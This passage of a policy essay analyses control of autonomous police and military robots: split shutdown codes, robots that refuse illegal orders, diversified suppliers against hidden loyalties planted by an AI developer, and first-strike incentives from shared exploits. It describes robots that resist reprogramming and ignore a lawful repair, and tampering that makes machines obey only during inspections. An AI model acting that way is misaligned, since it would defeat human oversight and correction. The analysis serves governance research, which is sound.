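A spy can use a stolen encryption key for years without being noticed, but nobody can shut down 2,000 robots in secret, and the police could change the shutdown code afterwards. The direct effect of a shutdown is also easier to reverse, because technicians can restart the robots, while a spy still knows what he has read.

Designers can also limit a stop order so that it can only stop the robot, for example by giving it a separate channel, whereas a key to someone's messages reveals everything in them. However, the warning in *Keys Under Doormats* about complexity still applies. The part of the robot that receives the stop order has to accept outside messages, and a mistake in it might let an intruder do more than stop the robot.

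Access to encrypted backups also puts at risk the privacy of millions of customers, nearly all of them innocent, while a stop order puts at risk a public armed force, which the public has good reason to want some control over.

But the public may also need the force. A stolen stop code would also stop robots that are guarding a hospital or protecting a minority from a mob. A plotter might need the robots out of the way for only an hour, so noticing the shutdown immediately would be little help. The Salt Typhoon hacks are a reason to expect foreign states to look for the code wherever people keep it.

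The Clipper chip is the most worrying precedent for supporters of a stop order, because Blaze showed how the owner of a device could defeat its built-in access and keep using it. A tyrant would want to do the same with his robots. His engineers could delete the code that obeys the court's stop order, or change it so that the robots obey during inspections and ignore the order afterwards. He could also buy different robots. According to Martin, officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services if they knew that the police had access. A ruler is more likely to switch than a criminal, since he has expert advice and his survival may depend on switching.

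The best reply is that removing the court's ability to stop the robots would take time and help. An elected president who wanted to disable the stop order would need technicians to change every robot, and one of them might tell a journalist. The court could also test the order each month on a few randomly chosen robots, which might reveal crude tampering. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but argues that other powerful people might defend them and that many leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy. A stop order is therefore more useful against a democracy's next president than against an established dictator, who would probably never have allowed one.

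### A code that three of five institutions must use

The shutdown code can be split among several institutions so that none of them holds all of it. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a code among five holders so that any three can recover it, but any two together learn nothing about it.

Suppose the code is 7. The designer chooses a curve that has a height of 7 where x is zero, such as

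y = x² + 2x + 7

and gives each institution one point on it. The supreme court gets (1, 10), parliament (2, 15), the electoral commission (3, 22), the manufacturer (4, 31) and an allied government (5, 42). Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of these points, so any three institutions can work out the curve and the code. Two points fit a different curve for every possible code. (A real system uses enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that two points reveal nothing at all.)

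Alternatively, each institution could have a separate key, and the robots could lock their guns after receiving valid orders from three institutions. This is safer in one respect, because nobody has to assemble the whole code where a thief could copy it.

Suppose each institution has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a stop if the ruler starts killing protesters, and a thief has a 10 per cent chance of stealing each institution's share within a year. If these chances are independent, the number of shares required greatly affects both how likely the institutions are to stop the force and how likely a thief is to be able to.

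| Shares needed | Chance of a stop during a massacre | If two institutions refuse | Chance that a thief can stop the force within a year | If he already has two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 99% | 90% | 8% | Certain |
| Three of five | 94% | 51% | 0.9% | 27% |
| Four of five | 74% | Zero | 0.05% | 3% |

If three shares are needed to switch off the robots, a ruler who captured the court and parliament could still be stopped, but only if the electoral commission, the manufacturer and the ally all agreed. If any of them hesitated, the robots would go on shooting. The same would be true if the court and parliament were honest but refused to use their shares because they believed the ruler's claim that the protesters were terrorists.

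A plotter who had captured the same two institutions could not stop a lawful force with their shares alone, but he would need only one more share, which he could try to steal, buy or get by trickery.

The true figures would probably be worse, because the chances are not independent. A ruler who can pack the court can probably also choose the electoral commissioners and arrest the manufacturer's directors. The ally might then be the only holder left, and the ruler could accuse it of attacking the country. Putting more shares abroad would make them harder to capture but give foreign governments more power over the police.

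A shutdown code split among three institutions might stop a crackdown that lasted for days. But the institutions could not meet and vote within minutes, so the police would still need a faster halt command for accidents.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Robots could instead be built to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers have a duty to do. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that automated forces will need this ability and must also resist illegal attempts to change their programming. Refusing an order to overthrow democracy would be no use, he said, if the machines then let the person who gave it reprogram them.

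Shulman wants rival political groups to audit the machines' rules together, and a large supermajority to approve those rules. He compares this to election supervision in the United States, where both parties have representatives because a referee from one party would not be credible. Courts might also have to decide cases very quickly when someone broke the rules.

Building robots that refuse to shoot protesters would, if it worked, have a large advantage over a stop order. Each robot could refuse within a fraction of a second, without waiting for anyone to vote, and could still protect people from a gunman in the next street. There would also be no stop code to steal.

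Deciding what is illegal is difficult. Shulman mentions crises in Latin America in which the president and congress each claimed to be in the right, the supreme court was divided, and the army chose a side. Robots would need instructions for such a case, and whoever wrote those instructions might decide who governed the country.

Forethought considers three ways for machines to interpret an unclear rule and finds a danger in each. If they follow what the author of the rule intended, the author has too much power and may have intentions nobody else can see. If they defer to a committee, such as a court, it could seize power, because the machines would obey even an absurd ruling that human soldiers would ignore. If they rely on their own reading of the text, they may act on a loophole nobody foresaw. Forethought recommends testing the rules on a huge number of unlikely cases, but accepts that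 nobody will think of every case.

A ruler who controls parliament can make his orders legal. Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on the country's own citizens, and leaving any uprising to human soldiers. That would protect protesters from such a ruler, but the country would have to keep a human army and could not have robot police with guns that fire autonomously.

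Resistance to reprogramming could make accidents worse. Suppose a faulty update makes the imagined city's robots mistake umbrellas for rifles, and they take the engineers' repair for an illegal attempt to disarm them. They would refuse the repair and keep shooting. Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off switch that people control and that does not depend on a trained model's judgement. But anyone holding the switch could disarm machines that were lawfully resisting a coup.

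The robots would also judge legality in the same way, so one convincingly forged court order might lead all 2,000 to treat a massacre as lawful. Some human officers would probably doubt the order or refuse it anyway. Nobody has yet shown that AI can reliably recognise an illegal order when a skilled person tries to disguise it.

### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, mainly so that no supplier can secretly make a whole army loyal to itself. If four companies each provided 500 of the city's robots, a disloyal company could make only a quarter of them loyal to itself. No outsider would need a stop code, and a company that wanted to keep its market share would have a reason to report a rival's tampering.

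However, Forethought warns that the four companies might all use the same developer's AI to design and program their robots. That developer could then plant the same hidden loyalty in all the robots. Forethought therefore wants the AI to come from several developers too, but this may be impossible if one developer is far ahead of the rest.

A quarter of the force might also be enough for a coup if the other robots did nothing, as in Tom Davidson's example of a plotter with 10 per cent. To prevent this, the other 1,500 would need orders to fight the disloyal 500, possibly in the middle of the city. Using several suppliers also offers little protection from a ruler who lawfully commands every make of robot.

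Forethought proposes dividing command to address that problem. Officers could each control a small group of machines, or large operations could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto an unlawful order. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, because the officers could refuse, but there would be few of them. If 20 officers each commanded 100 of the city's robots, a ruler who needed 200 robots would have to win over only two officers, as long as the other 18 stood aside.

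## Would a shared flaw tempt rival states to strike first?

Buying robots from several suppliers can protect a government from a disloyal company, and may also make a foreign attack less likely. If all the robots share one design, a rival state with an exploit that works on every one of them might try a disarming first strike, an attack meant to remove an enemy's forces before they can fight back. A government that fears such a strike has a reason to attack first.

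### Why it matters who shoots first

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

Schelling compared American and Soviet nuclear forces to two gunfighters in a Western. Each can kill the other, but whoever shoots first lives, so both have a reason to draw early. If each were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling argued that nuclear weapons likewise keep the peace only if enough of them would survive a surprise attack. On this view, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

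Large missile forces are harder to disarm than small ones. In Schelling's example, a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker needs just over 200 missiles to bring a force of 200 below 100. Against a force of 400 it needs more than 800, and against a force of 800 it needs more than 2,400. Schelling concluded that if both countries agreed to limit their missiles, a high limit might be safer than a low one.

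### One exploit against a whole force

Schelling's arithmetic depends on the attacker having to destroy weapons one at a time. An exploit that stops 2,000 identical robots could stop 20,000 just as easily. Paul Scharre said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that fear of a disarming strike pushes countries such as China to expand their nuclear arsenals. Buying more robots with the same flaw would not reassure a government in the same way.

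Such an attack might also kill nobody, at least at first, so a leader who would hesitate to bomb a neighbour's barracks might be willing to switch off its robots.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, comes to a similar conclusion about nuclear forces in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026). She argues that a state has most reason to strike deliberately when its enemy's network depends on a few large hubs with few routes between them, because an attacker can then be fairly sure of doing widespread and lasting damage. Shared components, such as one type of chip or navigation system, create a similar danger. Varied weapons reduce it because the attacker needs a separate exploit and way in for each type.

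Schneider accepts that governments have good reasons to centralise, because a centralised network is more efficient and easier to control. A ruler who distrusts his own officers has a particularly strong reason to do so.

Schneider had already described this "capability-vulnerability paradox" in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the American defence think tank CNAS. Digital technology makes an army more effective, but the more the army depends on it, the more an enemy can gain by attacking that technology early. A weaker state may be able to win only by crippling the stronger state's networks at the start. The stronger state knows this, so it has a reason to destroy the weaker state's means of attack first. Schneider compares this to Japan's dependence on oil, which contributed to its decision to attack Pearl Harbor after an American embargo threatened its navy's fuel supply.

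She also gives an example of what a small disarming strike might look like. In 2007 Israeli aircraft entered Syria without any reaction from its fairly capable air defences. Later reports suggested that a cyberattack might have shut the defences down, but even if it did, Israel still had to send aircraft.

A ruler who used the same robots as police and soldiers could lose both at once if a rival state exploited a flaw in them. A foreign army would have little reason to target the police if the country also had plenty of separate soldiers. Even then, the ruler might fear losing his police as much as a military defeat, because he needs them to stay in power.

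### When fear is enough to start a war

Suppose two neighbouring states each have a homogeneous robot army. A state loses nothing if there is peace, 40 units if it strikes first (in casualties, sanctions and lost trade), and 100 if it loses its army to the other's strike. If it thinks the other will strike with probability p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p. Striking first therefore gives it a lower expected loss when p is above 40 per cent, even though it would much rather have peace.

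Now suppose the state buys a varied force, so that many of its robots would survive an attack and its loss from a strike would be only 50. Its expected loss from waiting is then 50p, and it strikes first only if p is above 80 per cent. The neighbour is safer too, because the state has less reason to strike out of fear.

A state's decision also depends on how varied its rival's robots are. A first strike will work less well against a varied force, and the attacker might lose 70 instead of 40.

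| | Rival has a homogeneous force | Rival has a varied force |
|---|---|---|
| State has a homogeneous force | Strikes if p is above 40% | Strikes if p is above 70% |
| State has a varied force | Strikes if p is above 80% | Never strikes |

When both forces are varied, a state does worse by striking first than by suffering a strike, so neither would attack even if it were certain that the other was about to. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Schelling's argument that a country can gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. By the same reasoning, a state might be safer if it told its rival about a flaw in the rival's robots, though it would lose the chance to exploit that flaw.

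In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book, Schelling asked whether two countries' fears of each other can multiply. He found that they do not if both leaders calculate calmly and know how likely the other is to attack by mistake or out of aggression. If both chances are below the threshold for striking first, each leader can see that neither has a reason to attack, so worrying about the other's fear changes nothing. If either chance is above the threshold, both attack. In the example, a rise in either chance from 39 to 41 per cent could turn an uneasy peace into certain war.

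One country's fear of attack can increase its enemy's fear if frightened countries are more likely to attack by mistake. Schelling describes a warning system whose operators may mistake a plane for a seagull or a seagull for a plane. A country that expects an attack will tell its operators to act on weaker evidence. They will miss fewer planes but react to more seagulls, which gives the enemy more to fear, and the enemy may then start acting on weaker evidence too.

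Suppose each state has a 10 per cent chance of attacking whatever the other does, and fear adds half of the other state's chance of attacking. Both chances then settle at 20 per cent, which is 10 plus half of 20. If fear adds four-fifths, they settle at 50 per cent. A 50 per cent chance of being attacked is enough to make a state strike deliberately if its force is homogeneous, but not if its force is varied.

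Autonomous forces could leave less time to catch a false alarm, such as a seagull mistaken for a plane. Scharre told Rodriguez that he worries about "flash wars", in which machines on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but armies have no equivalent. Scharre expects this kind of warfare to be decades away.

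### An exploit is hard to save and hard to threaten with

A government can store a missile for decades, but a routine software update can make an exploit useless overnight, possibly without warning. This adds to the pressure to use the exploit early.

Suppose a state with a homogeneous force thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will strike, and expects to know for certain in a month. If its exploit is sure to last, it can wait and strike only if it has to. Its expected loss from waiting is then 0.6 × 40, or 24, which is less than the loss of 40 from striking now. But suppose there is an even chance that an update removes the exploit during the month, leaving the state unable to strike first. If the rival is going to strike, the state then loses 40 if the exploit survives and 100 if it doesn't, an average of 70. This raises the expected loss from waiting to 0.6 × 70, or 42,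 so the state does slightly better to strike at once.

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, find a similar pressure in CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War programme known from documents obtained by an East German spy. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders to aircraft and submarines in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that the United States could have used these methods only once, because the Soviet Union would then have restored its communications and learned how the attack worked. Blocking communications therefore made sense only as part of a strike on Soviet nuclear weapons.

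An exploit is also a poor deterrent. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because seeing them did not help an enemy stop them. A government that demonstrates an exploit, however, shows the other side's engineers what to repair. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Gartzke and Lindsay, but software makers repaired the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that such attacks are better suited to winning a conflict than to warning an opponent.

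This secrecy can cause a war that neither side would choose if both knew the facts. Suppose one state can switch off its rival's robots, and the rival's ruler does not know it. He refuses to back down in a border dispute because he trusts his army, and his opponents refuse because they know his army will not work. If they told him, he might give way, but he might also have the flaw repaired. So they say nothing, and both sides go to war expecting to win.

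Discovering an intrusion does not necessarily make things safer. If the ruler cannot repair the flaw in time, he may make concessions or attack while some of his robots still work. If he repairs it, his army is as strong as he thought, but he now knows that his neighbour was preparing to disable it. He may also react to an intrusion that never happened.

Flaws that are slow to fix would make better threats. Gartzke and Lindsay note that an attacker might reveal that it has sabotaged hardware and still have time to exploit the sabotage, because replacing hardware is slow. An attacker could therefore use a flaw in a chip inside every robot to extract concessions until technicians replaced the chips.

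### Reasons to hold back

An attacker cannot be sure that an exploit will work, and a secret way into a military network is hard to obtain and keep. Lindsay (2019) stresses these difficulties in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, although he thinks most nuclear states have some ability to attack each other's command systems. In the example, suppose the exploit has a 60 per cent chance of working and a failed attack is as bad as suffering a strike. The average loss from striking first then rises from 40 to 64, and the threshold rises from 40 to 64 per cent.

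This helps only if leaders recognise the uncertainty. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used war games to study how people behave when they hold a cyber exploit or fear that an enemy does. The results suggest that misplaced confidence in an exploit can contribute to unplanned nuclear escalation. A general who has spent five years preparing an exploit may also be reluctant to tell a president that it might fail.

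Most countries would still have forces without the shared flaw. Human soldiers would protect a state as a second make of robot would, because no software exploit can switch them off. Nuclear weapons would deter an attack even more strongly, as long as they could survive a first strike.

But nuclear weapons can also make a mistake far more dangerous. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces are under attack if it mistakes spying for sabotage or if malware spreads by accident from ordinary military systems. If the same robots guarded city streets and nuclear bases, an attack meant only to stop the ones policing the streets might look like the start of a nuclear war.

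The record of cyberattacks is also fairly reassuring. Schneider's 2026 article cites studies of large numbers of cyber incidents, of hacking during conventional wars, of war games and of surveys. These studies suggest that cyberattacks are not associated with more violent crises and may sometimes calm them. Gartzke and Lindsay think talk of cyberwar is usually overblown because hacking mostly adds to the power of already strong states. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, a 2020 paper, takes the middle position that the effect of cyber capabilities depends on the political situation.

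However, the armies in this record relied on people who could keep fighting when their computers failed, so it is weaker evidence about an army that cannot move without its software. An exploit that would give an attacker only some advantage against human troops could decide a war against identical robots.

It is also unclear whether autonomous weapons favour the attacker. Zachary Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, points out that they may make starting a war seem less risky, since fewer of the attacker's soldiers would be in danger. But he adds that defenders can more easily arrange their surroundings to confuse an invader's machines, and that interference might make weapons fire on their own side. A state that disabled its neighbour's robots and then invaded with its own could find that its own were no more reliable.

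### What a foreign strike could mean for civilians

No state is known to have switched off another's automated police, so the effects on civilians are largely guesswork. A strike could free people from a dictator if an opposition was ready to govern and the robots stayed disabled long enough. But the foreign government would choose the time to suit itself, perhaps three in the morning before an invasion, when no protesters were on the streets.

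A foreign state with an exploit might be able to interrupt a massacre of protesters, but it would struggle to deter one, because threatening to use the exploit would prompt the ruler's engineers to look for the flaw.

Disabling a rival's robot police could also leave its civilians with no police at all. After American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, looters ransacked ministries, hospitals and the national museum in Baghdad. The occupiers could ask former Iraqi police officers to return to work, but a city policed only by robots might have no former officers to call back, and the foreign state that had disabled the robots might have no troops nearby.

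A rival state with troops nearby would probably need to use them soon, because a stoppage may last only hours. To eliminate the force permanently, it would have to destroy the robots where they stood, many of them in residential streets, or occupy the city before they restarted. An attack that began without casualties could then become an ordinary invasion.

The invader might prefer to take over the robots. Occupying a hostile city usually takes many soldiers, but an invader that controlled 2,000 working police robots could manage with far fewer. It would also inherit the old regime's cameras, records of residents' faces and lists of suspects.

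A foreign army may also be less careful than the Belarusian hackers, who said they had left railway signals alone for safety reasons. A general who expects war within hours may accept a greater risk that a hurried exploit meant to stop the robots will instead make them shoot people.

Fear of a strike could make a ruler's robots more dangerous even if no strike ever comes. Schneider warns that nuclear states that fear losing control of their weapons may put them on high alert and delegate in advance the authority to use them, which makes an accidental launch more likely. Similarly, a ruler could tell his robots to treat a lost connection as a sign of attack and to defend government buildings by force without waiting for orders.

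Suppose the robots lose contact with headquarters twice a year for ordinary reasons, and a foreign attack comes once in 20 years. There would be 40 false alarms for every real attack. Some would probably come during demonstrations, because large crowds can overload a mobile network. The robots might then mistake protesters outside a ministry for invaders, and nobody at headquarters could call them back.

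The ruler could instead follow Schneider's advice to nuclear states, which is to spread out their networks and keep the ability to operate by hand. For a police force, that would mean using several makes of robot and keeping some human officers. A foreign state would then gain less from a single exploit, but the ruler would again depend on people who could refuse his orders. He would only have to change a setting to let the robots act on their own.
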